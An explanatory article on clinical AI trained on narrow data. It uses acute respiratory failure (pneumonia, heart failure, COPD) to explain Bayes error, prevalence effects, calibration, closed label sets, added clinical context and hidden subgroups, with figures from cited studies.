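# Clinical AI trained on narrow data: ambiguous symptoms, look-alike conditions and when to defer

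## Ambiguous symptoms, look-alike conditions and narrow training data

Clinical AI is software that uses data about a patient to estimate what is wrong, what is likely to happen next or which treatment to give. Most current systems learn to do this from records of past cases. Such a system can perform well on the kind of case it learned from and still fail on an ambiguous one, where the facts known so far fit two or more conditions that need different care. The cause is often narrow data, meaning training data that leave out much of what matters in care, such as the patient's history, the less common diagnoses or how an illness develops over several days. A system cannot learn to use a fact that separates two conditions if that fact never appeared in its training data.

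Most ambiguous cases come from look-alike conditions, which produce the same or nearly the same findings. Doctors also find them hard to tell apart, and how doctors handle them is the best place to begin.

### From a complaint to a treatment

A consultation usually starts with a complaint, such as breathlessness. The clinician asks when it began, records past illnesses and medicines, examines the patient and forms a differential diagnosis. This is a list of the conditions that could explain the findings, ordered by likelihood and danger. A clinician may want to rule out an unlikely condition first if missing it could kill the patient. Test results then move conditions up or down the list. Treatment starts when one condition is likely enough, or when waiting would be riskier than treating.

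*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of ambiguous symptoms. A 70-year-old woman who smokes heavily arrives at the emergency department with new shortness of breath. She has chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways, so a flare-up is an obvious candidate. She also has a blood cancer, which weakens the defences against infection, and a slightly raised white cell count, so pneumonia is possible. She regularly takes a drug prescribed for heart failure, among other conditions. The most helpful blood test for heart failure would be BNP, which rises when the heart is under strain, but she has no BNP result.

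The AI model in that study used only the chest X-ray, laboratory results, vital signs such as temperature and pulse, and demographics. Context means facts about the patient or setting beyond a model's inputs. For a model like this one, it includes this woman's COPD, cancer and medicines, as well as the examination, earlier results and local disease rates.

Doctors often have to treat patients before they are sure of the diagnosis. *Diagnostic Discordance, Uncertainty, and Treatment Ambiguity in Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Jones, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) examined the records of about 2.4 million stays at 118 US Veterans Affairs medical centres. Among patients diagnosed with pneumonia at arrival or discharge, the two diagnoses disagreed in 57% of cases. Of those diagnosed with pneumonia at arrival, 36% no longer had that diagnosis at discharge. One patient in ten received antibiotics,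 steroids and diuretics within 24 hours, in effect being treated for three different conditions at once. Within 30 days, 14.4% of patients whose pneumonia diagnosis came only after arrival had died, compared with 10.6% of those diagnosed with pneumonia at both points, though records of this kind cannot show that the delay caused the difference. A patient's response to treatment is also evidence about the diagnosis, and in a statement from University of Utah Health (2024), Barbara Jones, who led the study, urged clinicians and patients to question the diagnosis if treatment does not help.

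### The running example: acute respiratory failure

In acute respiratory failure, the lungs can no longer supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. More than three million hospital patients in the United States develop it each year, according to *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2021). Three of its most common causes have different standard treatments. Pneumonia, a lung infection, calls for antibiotics. Heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid backs up into the lungs, calls for diuretics, which make the kidneys remove fluid. A flare-up of COPD calls for steroids, which calm the inflamed airways, usually alongside inhaled drugs that open them.

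Giving everyone all three treatments would not solve the problem. Balen, Hebrard and colleagues (2025), in *Lung and cardiac ultrasound for respiratory distress in the elderly*, the protocol for a French trial, class diuretics as inappropriate for pneumonia and COPD, and steroids as inappropriate for pneumonia and heart failure. Mistakes are common. Ray, Birolleau and colleagues (2006), in *Acute respiratory failure in the elderly*, followed 514 emergency patients with an average age of 80. The emergency doctors missed a diagnosis in 20% and gave inappropriate treatment to 32%. Among patients who received inappropriate treatment, 25% died in hospital, compared with 11% of the rest. Sicker patients are probably harder to diagnose, which would explain some of that gap, but Balen and colleagues cite later work in which the link with mortality held after adjustment for other factors.

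A patient can also have several of the three conditions, or none. In a 2021 study by Jabbour and colleagues, physicians reviewed the full hospital records of 1,618 patients with acute respiratory failure. They found pneumonia in 31%, heart failure in 22% and COPD in 8%. One patient in ten had more than one of these, and by the published counts 778 patients, nearly half, had none. Although the reviewers could see the whole stay, including the response to treatment, two reviewers agreed about pneumonia only 78% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.47. The reference diagnoses used to train a model are therefore somewhat uncertain.

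### Three kinds of clinical AI

A risk score turns measurements such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results into the probability of some event. Hospitals use such scores to flag inpatients who may be about to deteriorate. An image classifier takes a picture, such as a chest X-ray or a mammogram, and gives a probability for each diagnosis on a fixed list, called a closed label set. The model must choose from this list even if the patient's condition is not on it. A language model, the kind of general AI system behind chatbots, is trained on large amounts of text. It takes a description of the case in ordinary words and writes an answer, so it can name any condition that its training text covered.

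The 2021 model by Jabbour and colleagues combined an image classifier with a risk score. A neural network processed the chest X-ray, and the program used its output together with 326 yes-or-no features drawn from vital signs, laboratory results and demographics. The model estimated separate probabilities for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, so it could report several conditions or none. On the patients whom at least three physicians had reviewed, about 100 in each test, it did roughly as well as a randomly chosen reviewer for pneumonia and heart failure, and better for COPD. The reviewer had read the entire record and the model had not, so a system can be useful even when its data are narrow.

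Language models have done still better on written cases. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarises a Stanford–Harvard review of the field that covers 2025 studies in which language models matched or outperformed physicians at diagnosis and treatment planning. Those studies used fixed cases, in which somebody had already chosen and written down the relevant facts, whereas at the bedside somebody still has to find them.

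### Five ways in which data can be narrow

One system can have several of these gaps at the same time.

- Inputs: the data lack a kind of information that clinicians use. Jabbour and colleagues left past illnesses out of their 2021 model, because hospitals mostly code them after discharge, so a patient's known COPD could not affect its estimate.
- Diagnoses: the label set omits conditions that patients really have. The same model has no label for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, which Ray and colleagues found in 18% of their patients.
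- Patients and sites: the cases come from few hospitals or few groups of people. When Jabbour and colleagues took their model from Michigan to a hospital in Boston, it became worse at telling pneumonia patients from the others.
- Difficulty of cases: the data contain mostly clear-cut examples. A developer who discards every X-ray on which the reviewing doctors disagreed has discarded the ambiguous cases.
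- Time: the data hold a snapshot of an illness that changes. A model that takes only the latest temperature cannot tell a fever that has been climbing for two days from one that is settling.

Developers can widen the training data. The Swedish model in *A novel interpretable deep learning model for diagnosis* learned from all 10,315 adult emergency visits for breathlessness in one region over two and a half years, with up to five years of earlier records for each patient. Its labels are heart failure, COPD, pneumonia and "other diagnoses". The last label indicates that none of the three named conditions fits, but the clinician still has to work out the diagnosis.

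### How to read the performance figures

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the system correctly identifies. Those it misses are false negatives. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the system correctly clears. Those it wrongly reports as having the condition are false positives. Prevalence is the share of patients in a given group who have the condition.

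Prevalence matters more than newcomers tend to expect. Jabbour and colleagues' 2021 model had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 60% for pneumonia, and 68% and 94% for COPD. The table applies these figures to 1,000 patients. The middle row shows a hypothetical hospital where only 18% of patients have pneumonia, the rate based on the Boston patients' diagnosis codes and drug records, and where sensitivity and specificity are assumed to stay the same.

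| Condition and prevalence | Correctly reported | Missed | Wrongly reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, 31% | 251 | 59 | 276 | 48% |
| Pneumonia, 18% | 146 | 34 | 328 | 31% |
| COPD, 8% | 54 | 26 | 55 | 50% |

Even with a specificity of 94%, the model produces about one false positive for every COPD patient it finds because so few patients have COPD.

Unlike sensitivity and specificity, the AUROC does not depend on where the developer sets the cut-off for a positive report. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. The model's AUROC for pneumonia fell from 0.71 in Michigan to 0.65 in Boston, where cases were labelled by the same method, while its AUROC for heart failure was 0.82 in both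 places.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and outcomes. In a well-calibrated model, predictions of 70% come true about 70% of the time. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every probability from a well-calibrated model would make the probabilities too low without changing the order of the patients or the AUROC. Moving a model to a hospital where pneumonia is less common can make its probabilities too high, because they still reflect the old prevalence.

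### Two reasons for a doubtful answer

Suppose a well-calibrated model gives a patient a 50% probability of pneumonia. Half of patients with these findings may have pneumonia and half something else, in which case only new information about this patient will help (aleatoric uncertainty). But if a model learned from too few similar patients, its 50% estimate is itself unreliable, and more training cases would improve it (epistemic uncertainty).

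COPD is an example of the shortage of cases, with only 137 patients in the Michigan data. Jabbour and colleagues split the data at random five times and trained a new model on each split, and sensitivity for COPD ranged from 44% to 81%. Some of that variation must come from the test sets, which had only about 26 COPD patients each. A larger collection of patients would fix both the shortage of training cases and the small test sets.

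*Diagnostic discordance and differential diagnoses of community-acquired pneumonia in the emergency department* (Simon, Fuge and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,385 initial pneumonia diagnoses by emergency doctors in Hannover with the discharge records. Only about half were confirmed. The rate elsewhere may well be better, because the hospital is a transplant centre with many unusual patients and discharge records are an imperfect standard. Routine tests barely separated the two groups. The middle half of values for C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, ranged from 37 to 159 mg/L in confirmed cases and from 22 to 127 mg/L in the others. Together with body temperature, it accounted for about 5% of the variation in who had pneumonia. Data from another hundred thousand patients with the same tests would have helped the doctors little, because the ranges would be more precise but would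 still overlap. A bedside ultrasound scan of the lungs and heart might settle the diagnosis for an individual patient.

### From de Dombal's program to Isabel

Surgeons in Leeds faced most of these difficulties half a century ago. Tim de Dombal and his team wrote a program for acute abdominal pain that chose among seven diagnoses using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability with new evidence. In their trial of 304 patients, published in 1972, the program's first choice matched the final diagnosis in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior clinician on each case. Eight patients had conditions outside the list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, which the program could not diagnose.

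The program did less well outside Leeds. In eight British centres, it was right in 68.2% of 5,739 cases (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986, *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*). At three Scottish hospitals, a program of this type was right in between 48% and 59% of cases, compared with 65% for clinicians (Sutton, 1989, *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*). Hasman (1999), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, points to referral habits, which changed how common each disease was among the patients, and to doctors at different hospitals understanding the same terms differently.

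A program's effect on care is a separate question from its accuracy. Doctors in the eight centres made the right first diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before the program arrived and in 65.3% afterwards. Structured paper forms alone raised the figure to 56.7% in the hospitals that tried them without a computer. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of the field, Sutton (1989) credited much of the benefit to the forms and some to the feedback that doctors received.

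When De Dombal's team tried adding more diagnoses to the list, such as gynaecological disorders, performance fell. Other groups set out to cover a wide range of diseases from the start, with INTERNIST-1 in Pittsburgh, DXplain in Boston and, from 1999, Isabel, which began with children's diseases and accepts findings as free text. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* reported that Isabel's list included the final diagnosis 95% of the time in an early evaluation on 99 invented cases and 100 real patients, but one of the developers had typed in the findings. *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases* reported a rate of about half for Isabel and a rival program. That was still useful, because on 50 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, two doctors without specialist expertise found the diagnosis in 14, fewer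 than either program. A longer list lets a program consider more diagnoses, but the program can still miss the right one if nobody enters a key finding.

### The order of the work

Anyone building a clinical AI system, or judging whether one is fit for use, should first check whether its inputs can tell the conditions apart, because no later step can recover a distinction that the inputs do not contain. If the inputs can do so at least some of the time, the next steps are to audit the training data for missing groups and misleading patterns, then test the system on incomplete and ambiguous cases, and then compare it with clinicians to see which facts the clinicians add. The measure of uncertainty is chosen after these checks, since it has to suit the rules for when the system answers, asks for another fact or defers, meaning it passes the decision to a clinician. The last step is to set up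 that handover, along with regular audits of the cases that the system decided alone.

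## Checking whether the inputs can tell the conditions apart

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with the same pattern on their chest X-rays, 600 have only pneumonia and 400 have only heart failure. A model that receives only the X-ray cannot tell these patients apart, so it does best by answering "pneumonia" every time, which is wrong for 40% of them. Answering "pneumonia" for a random 60% and "heart failure" for the rest would be wrong for 48% on average.

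### The lowest error the inputs allow

Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) defines it as the best achievable error rate for a given distribution of data. To calculate it, take each patient's inputs, find the condition that is most likely given those inputs, and count the probability that the patient has something else:

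Bayes error = average over patients of [1 − P(most likely condition | inputs)]

A real model's error is the Bayes error plus any extra error from poor design or too little training data. More cases of the same kind can reduce only the extra error. With 1,000 patients, a developer would know the 40% figure to within about 3 percentage points, and with 100,000 to within about 0.3, but the X-ray-only model would still be wrong for about 40% of them.

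A new kind of input can lower the minimum. Suppose the model also receives one item from the patient's history that is present in 80% of the heart failure patients and 10% of the pneumonia patients.

| History item | Heart failure | Pneumonia | Best answer | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 320 | 60 | Heart failure | 60 |
| Absent | 80 | 540 | Pneumonia | 80 |

The total is 140 errors, so the minimum error rate falls from 40% to 14%. If staff recorded the item for a random half of the patients, the minimum would be 27%, halfway between the two.

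A fact can differ between the conditions without making the model more accurate. Suppose an item is present in 200 of 400 heart failure patients (50%) and 240 of 600 pneumonia patients (40%). Pneumonia is the more likely diagnosis whether or not the item is present, so the model's best answer is always "pneumonia" and the error stays at 40%. The probability of heart failure does change, from 36% without the item to 45% with it, which could matter if missing heart failure were the more dangerous mistake.

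An extra input can never raise the Bayes error, because the best possible model could ignore it. But real models have to learn what to ignore from a limited number of cases, so adding an input sometimes makes them worse.

### Estimating the minimum from real cases

Real patients almost never have identical inputs, so the counting method in the table doesn't work for them. One alternative uses soft labels, which are probabilities in place of a single diagnosis. If seven of ten doctors choose pneumonia for a case and three choose heart failure, the soft label is 70% pneumonia and 30% heart failure, and the estimated error for that case is 30%. Averaging over all cases gives the overall estimate. The calculation needs only the doctors' votes, so a hospital could do it without releasing patient records.

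The doctors must see exactly the same inputs that the model receives. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) gives the example of image collections in which people labelled high-resolution pictures that developers then shrank. The smaller pictures are harder to classify, but the labels do not reflect this. The same mismatch arises with Jabbour and colleagues' 2021 model for acute respiratory failure. The researchers reduced each X-ray to 512 × 512 pixels, while their physician reviewers read the entire hospital record. The reviewers' rate of disagreement therefore indicates how hard the full record was to interpret, not the minimum error for a small X-ray and a set of laboratory results.

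Votes can also be poor estimates of probabilities. In one test reported in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error*, an earlier method estimated a Bayes error higher than the error an existing image model had achieved. That estimate must be wrong, because the Bayes error is the lowest error any model can achieve. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* describes how to correct this by calibrating the soft labels against the known classes before averaging them.

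For most clinical teams, comparing two models is more practical than estimating the Bayes error, which is the lowest error any model could reach with the same inputs. They can train one model with a candidate input and one without it, then test both on the same patients. Any model's error on a large test set also gives an upper limit on the Bayes error. If the error stops falling as the training set grows, the inputs may not contain enough information to tell the conditions apart, although a poor model design can have the same effect.

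### What a change of setting does

The minimum depends on the mix of patients as well as on the inputs. Consider a finding with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Bayes' theorem is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the finding = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Here the multiplier is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. In a clinic where half of the patients have the condition, the odds go from 1:1 to 9:1, so 90% of patients with the finding have the condition. In a clinic where 2% have it, the odds go from 1:49 to 9:49, so about 16% of patients with the finding have the condition. Of 1,000 patients there, 18 of the 20 with the condition have the finding, and so do 98 of the 980 without it.

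At 2% prevalence, the finding does not lower the Bayes error. Even a patient who has the finding probably does not have the condition, so answering "absent" for everybody produces the fewest errors. That policy is wrong for only 2% of patients, but it misses everyone who has the condition. A system with a low error rate can therefore be useless, and the finding may still justify another test.

Software that detects bleeding inside the skull has this problem. According to the meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, about 40–50% of its alerts would be false among unselected emergency patients. A smaller share would be false in high-risk groups, such as elderly patients scanned after a fall, of whom 35–37% may have a bleed.

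If only prevalence has changed, a developer can correct a well-calibrated model without retraining it, by multiplying the model's odds by the new prevalence odds and dividing by the old ones. At a hospital where 18% of patients have pneumonia, rather than the original 31%, an estimate of 50% becomes about 33%.

A model's sensitivity and specificity often change between settings too. *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* tested one model for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, on several collections of heart recordings. The model had a sensitivity of 58.3% and a specificity of 99.3% on one collection, and 99.2% and 89.7% on another. At 2% prevalence, 63% of its positive reports would be correct with the first pair of figures. With the second pair, it would find nearly every case, but only about 16% of its positive reports would be correct. Correcting for prevalence alone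 would miss this difference, so the developer also needs some cases from the new setting.

### When the true diagnosis is not on the list

Many classifiers with a closed label set produce a raw score for each diagnosis and convert the scores to probabilities with a function called softmax:

probability of a diagnosis = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all diagnoses on the list

Suppose the scores are 2.0 for pneumonia, 0.5 for heart failure and 0 for COPD. Softmax takes their exponentials, 7.39, 1.65 and 1, and divides each by the total, which gives probabilities of 74%, 16% and 10%. These must add up to 100%, even if the patient has a pulmonary embolism. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of −8, −9.5 and −10 might mean that the patient resembles none of the three conditions, but they would give the same probabilities.

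Jabbour and colleagues' model avoids this problem because it gives each of the three conditions a separate probability, and all three can be low at once. But this helps only if the unlisted condition looks different from the listed ones. An embolism that looks like pneumonia on the inputs will still get a high score for pneumonia.

Language models can name almost any diagnosis, but tests often have them choose from a list, which is a large hint. In *ROUNDS* (2026), seven models averaged 76.9% accuracy with answer options and 57.0% without them. On one set of skin cases, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 44.3% without the options. A high multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence that a model could diagnose a patient without being given a list of options.

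#### Adding an "other" option

Adding "other" or "none of the above" to the list helps only if the model will choose it when it applies. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested this by replacing the right answer in 68 exam questions with "None of the other answers". Handler reports that accuracy dropped sharply across the leading systems of the time, by more than a third in some cases.

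Newer models still have difficulty recognizing when the right diagnosis isn't among the options. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) used 70 written cases, and in 18 of them the true diagnosis was missing from the options. With "None of the above" available, GPT-6 Luna chose it in 4 of those 18 cases and in none of the other 52. Another model, Laya, would look better on the 18 cases alone because it chose "None of the above" in 9 of them, but it also did so in 32 of the 52 cases where the right diagnosis was listed.

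Results also depend on what the option means. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Sol chose "None of the above" for 73.9% of the questions where that was correct, but chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 8.6% of the questions where that was correct. Nobody had told the model that some questions had no answer. GPT-4o, an older model, had improved from 3.7% to around half on such questions when it was told this, so the missing warning may explain part of GPT-6 Sol's failure.

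A classifier trained on hospital records learns the "other" category from whichever other conditions those records contain. One trained in 2019 would have had no COVID-19 patients in its training data, and might well have labelled later COVID-19 cases as pneumonia.

#### Stating the scope and refusing patients outside it

A developer can also publish the system's diagnostic scope, meaning the conditions it can identify and the patients it is for. The scope should list important exclusions by name. "Does not detect pulmonary embolism" is more useful to an emergency doctor than "detects three causes of respiratory failure". The scope should also be compared with the conditions that occur in the clinic. Records alone are an incomplete guide to these conditions, because they rarely include diseases that local doctors seldom consider.

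The software can exclude patients outside the model's scope. Jabbour and colleagues trained their model on patients who needed substantial breathing support, and they excluded people admitted after routine surgery. A hospital could turn those criteria into a check that runs before the model. Such a check works for facts known in advance, such as age or recent surgery, but it cannot exclude a patient because of an undiagnosed embolism. Methods that detect unfamiliar cases from the inputs may catch some of these patients, but not those whose inputs look ordinary.

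### Contextual errors

*One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) discusses missing information more broadly. It uses the term "contextual errors" for outputs that look plausible but miss critical facts about the patient or the situation. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in February 2026 as *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*.

One of their examples is a patient who comes to the emergency department with severe symptoms and has never attended an oncology appointment. A reminder to book one would be reasonable advice for many people, but it won't help if this patient lives far from the clinic, has no transport or cannot take time off work. In another, a patient with a rare disease has both neurological and lung symptoms. A neurologist and a lung specialist each consider the causes they know best, and neither recognises the one disease causing both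 sets of symptoms.

Li and colleagues argue that the usual ways of adapting a model to each new setting cannot keep up with the variety of medicine. Developers retrain models on local examples, write more detailed prompts or connect the models to databases, and they have to repeat much of this work for every specialty and population. Li and colleagues propose "context switching", in which a model adjusts its reasoning while handling a case, without retraining. For example, a model might classify a tumour from microscope slides when it has them, and from laboratory values and clinical notes when it does not. A risk score might use local disease rates. A system made of several specialised programs might pass each task to the most suitable one.

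The paper is a perspective that argues for all of this without experiments. Its patients are hypothetical, and it does not compare a context-switching system with an ordinary one. It cites stronger evidence for the underlying problem, including studies in which models lost accuracy when they were moved between hospitals. Parts of the remedy already exist, and the correction for prevalence described above is a simple example.

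The Bayes error limits what the remedy could do. Adjusting the reasoning cannot separate the 600 pneumonia patients from the 400 with heart failure if the model still has only the X-ray. A person or a program has to obtain the history item. Li and colleagues partly accept this, since they want models to detect missing information and request it.

### Does adding context help?

The acute respiratory failure study is an early test of the idea. Jabbour and colleagues trained one model on the X-rays alone, one on the health-record data alone, and one on both. The table gives the median AUROC over five random splits of the Michigan data.

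| Condition | X-ray only | Records only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Heart failure | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| COPD | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

With the cut-off set so that half of all positive reports were correct, the combined model found 68% of COPD patients, compared with 41% for the X-ray model and 29% for the records model. The benefit of combining the inputs was less certain for heart failure, because the combined model beat both of the others in only one of the five splits. At the Boston hospital, the combined model again had the highest average AUROC, at 0.78 compared with 0.75 for X-rays alone.

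Even one line of text can carry a lot of information. Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, predicted five chest X-ray findings from the images, the doctor's stated reason for requesting them, or both. Two images alone gave an average AUROC of 0.694, the reason alone gave 0.749, and the images and reason together gave 0.780. The images were at a disadvantage because the researchers processed them with a network trained on everyday photographs and did not adapt it to X-rays.

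Shahid and Iqbal also show how easily such a test can go wrong. A program had extracted the "correct" findings from the radiologists' reports. When the researchers gave a model the text of those reports, the AUROC rose to 0.979, and it stayed above 0.973 after they deleted the names of the findings. The model was mostly recovering answers the radiologists had already written down. A useful test of context can include only information the clinic would have when the model runs.

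Context can also inflate the apparent skill of a model that never receives it directly. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, used discharge summaries from earlier admissions to estimate each patient's risk before the X-ray. They then matched patients who had a finding with patients who did not have it but had nearly the same estimated risk. Among the matched patients, an X-ray model's AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.722 for pneumothorax (air around the lung) and from 0.92 to 0.85 for fluid around the lung.

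One explanation is that the model had been inferring the patient's background from the image as a shortcut. Another is that high-risk patients without the finding have X-rays that are harder to read. Wang and colleagues could not separate the two. Either way, the matched comparison is close to the task a doctor faces with look-alike conditions, and the lower figure is the better guide to how much the image will add to what the doctor knows.

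#### A study that found no clear gain

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models*, tested how added context affected three language models' diagnoses of 301 patients with liver, lung or breast disease. Surgery and laboratory examination had confirmed every patient's diagnosis. The researchers first gave the models basic patient details and the radiologist's written description of the scan, then added the main complaint or history, and then the key laboratory results. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses.

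| Organ and model | Scan description | + complaint or history | + laboratory results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver, DeepSeek-R1 | 68.3% | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| Liver, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.3% | 71.3% | 75.2% |
| Liver, GPT-4o | 64.4% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Lung, DeepSeek-R1 | 68.5% | 76.1% | 69.6% |
| Lung, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 78.3% | 70.7% |
| Lung, GPT-4o | 73.9% | 69.6% | 71.7% |
| Breast, DeepSeek-R1 | 67.6% | 65.7% | 65.7% |
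| Breast, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.8% | 65.7% | 64.8% |
| Breast, GPT-4o | 66.7% | 64.8% | 63.9% |

None of the gains was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but this does not show that context is unhelpful. With about 100 patients per organ, the study could easily have missed a real improvement of several percentage points, and all three models improved at both steps for the liver. The added context was also limited. For liver and lung patients, the "history" was only the main complaint, and a complaint such as a cough would do little to distinguish one lung tumour from another.

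The difference between organs fits the idea that a fact helps only if it separates the conditions in question. Zhang and colleagues suggest that blood markers such as alpha-fetoprotein, which is often raised in liver cancer, are more informative for the liver than the available markers are for the lung or breast. GPT-4o named the correct disease in none of the 24 patients with benign lung disease at any stage, even after it received the extra facts. The sample may have been unusually hard, since doctors rarely operate on a benign growth they can recognise from a scan.

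Human readers also get mixed results from clinical context. *CheXthought* (2026) compared people who mentioned the context while reading an X-ray with people who read the same image without mentioning it. Those who mentioned it were more accurate on 29.4% of images and less accurate on 26.7%, with an average gain of 1.38 percentage points. The readers chose whether to use the context, so this was not a controlled experiment.

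### Why a model may not use the context it has

Models sometimes rely on one kind of input and neglect another. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave models a chest X-ray with accompanying text and asked whether the X-ray was normal. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 18% when the researchers replaced the text with that of a patient with the opposite result, but was 82% when they replaced the image instead and 83% when they gave it no image. Gemini 3 Pro's results were almost identical.

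Relying on the text is sensible if the text is usually right, and written notes about an X-ray often come close to stating the answer. But a model that relies on the text adds little to the notes and will repeat their mistakes. A developer who looked only at the 83% for both inputs together would not have noticed this reliance.

Irrelevant information can also make a model less accurate. When Restrepo and colleagues added five unrelated reports, such as a knee X-ray, the accuracy of the medical model MedGemma 1.5 fell from 85% to 71%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, so the strongest models no longer have much trouble with irrelevant information, at least in a task with two possible answers.

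Small models may fail to use the additional data. *Efficient Multimodal Clinical Question Answering for Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment* (2026) added health records to CT scans of the lung arteries. This improved the Gemma models in most settings, but not Qwen3.5 4B or MedGemma. Those two tended to give the most common answer regardless of the input, so their accuracy was high but they found few of the patients they were meant to identify.

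Other causes lie in how developers prepare and combine the data. Jabbour and colleagues added the record data to the X-ray features only near the end of their network, so a raised BNP could not change how the network processed the heart on the image. They chose this design because they had too few patients to retrain the whole network. Zhang and colleagues supplied laboratory values without each hospital's normal ranges, so the models lacked the information needed to determine whether a borderline value was high.

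### Checking each pair of look-alikes

A team can do most of this check on paper, before it trains or buys anything.

1. List the look-alikes. Start with the conditions on the label set, then add any others that produce similar findings in the intended clinic. Include rare conditions if missing one could kill the patient.
2. For each pair that needs different care, name the fact that separates them. Ask clinicians how often it occurs in each condition, and repeat the calculation from the start of this section with the clinic's own numbers.
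3. Follow that fact from the patient to the model. Somebody has to record it before the model runs, and it has to survive any shrinking, summarising or conversion into codes. Count how many patients lack it.
4. Change the fact in some test cases while keeping everything else the same. If the output does not move, the model is not using it.

The table applies the first three steps to the 2021 model. The facts in the middle column help tell the conditions apart, but none is decisive in every patient.

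| Pair | Facts that help to separate them | Does the model receive them? |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia and heart failure | BNP; ultrasound of the heart | BNP if someone has measured it; ultrasound no |
| Pneumonia and COPD flare-up | Known COPD; procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection | Known COPD no; procalcitonin if someone has measured it |
| Heart failure and COPD flare-up | BNP; known COPD | BNP if someone has measured it; known COPD no |
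| Pneumonia and pulmonary embolism | CT scan of the lung arteries | No, and the model has no label for embolism |

Knowing whether a patient has COPD would help with two of the four pairs, and most patients or their relatives could report it on arrival. Adding a question to the admission form might improve this model more than several thousand more X-rays. For the embolism, the team would have to add both an input and a label, or state that the system cannot rule it out. If no available information separates a pair, the system can report "pneumonia or heart failure" as a single result and leave the choice to a clinician who can examine the patient.

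## Checking the training data for missing groups and misleading patterns

A low Bayes error means that some model could separate two conditions using the available inputs, but whether a particular model learns to do so depends on its training cases. Those cases may include too few patients of one kind or lack a look-alike condition altogether. They may also contain a visible marker that happens to accompany the disease, or reflect what doctors did as much as how ill the patients were. Overall accuracy can hide any of these faults, especially if the test cases come from the same collection as the training cases.

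### Hidden subgroups

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 patients with pneumonia, 50 of whom have X-rays that look atypical.

| X-ray | Patients | Detected | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 950 | 912 | 38 | 96% |
| Atypical | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 932 | 68 | 93.2% |

The model has an overall sensitivity of 93.2%, but it misses most patients with atypical X-rays, who make up 5% of the pneumonia patients and 44% of the missed cases. At a hospital where a fifth of pneumonia patients had atypical X-rays, the same model would detect only 84.8% of pneumonia cases.

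Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, showed that a model can perform well overall but worse on some groups of cases. One example was a model from Adelaide that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.994. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures in the test set by location and appearance. The model had found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 91.1% of those through the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% of the subtle ones. The lower rate for subtle fractures matters because doctors are more likely to need help with those.

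A rare subgroup can still be easy for a model to classify. In a collection of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", only 11% of cases had metal implants, but a model recognised these images as abnormal with an AUROC of 0.98, because metal is conspicuous. For worn joints, which were much more common, the AUROC was 0.76. The signs of wear are subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60% of the worn joints as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this weakness was unlikely to harm patients, since joint wear is rarely urgent or unexpected.

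They tried three ways of finding such subgroups.

| Check | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians list the subgroups and label the test cases | A list agreed in advance and expert time | Any subgroup that nobody thought of |
| An expert reviews the model's errors | The wrong answers, with the original images | Rare subgroups, and patterns the expert does not notice |
| A program groups similar cases and compares their error rates | The network's internal numbers for each case, the correct diagnoses and an expert to interpret the groups | Subgroups that the network's numbers do not separate |

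The automatic method had mixed results. On X-rays of collapsed lungs, it produced a low-error group in which 84% of patients had a chest drain and a high-error group in which 17% did. On the limb X-rays, the two groups had almost the same share of metal implants (26% and 29%), so the method would not have revealed that subgroup.

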